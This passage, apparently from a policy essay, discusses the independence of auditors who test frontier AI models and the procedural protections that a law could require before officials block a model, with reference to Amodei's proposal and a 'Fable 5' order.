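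The criticism of the auditors has some merit whatever Amodei intends. Few organisations can test frontier models well, and many of their staff know people at the companies. Regulators could reduce the problem by assigning auditors instead of letting each company choose, and by barring auditors from taking money from the companies they examine. The AI Futures Project would combine the estimates of several assessors and give each assessor the same weight at every company, so that no company could benefit from a friendly assessor.

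Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. Amodei's June proposal briefly addressed it by limiting the blocking power to the four named dangers and calling for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Fable 5 order shows why that protection matters, since Anthropic complained at the time that officials had given it only verbal evidence. A law could require the government to put its evidence in writing, apply the same test to every comparable model on the market, and defend an emergency order before a judge within days.
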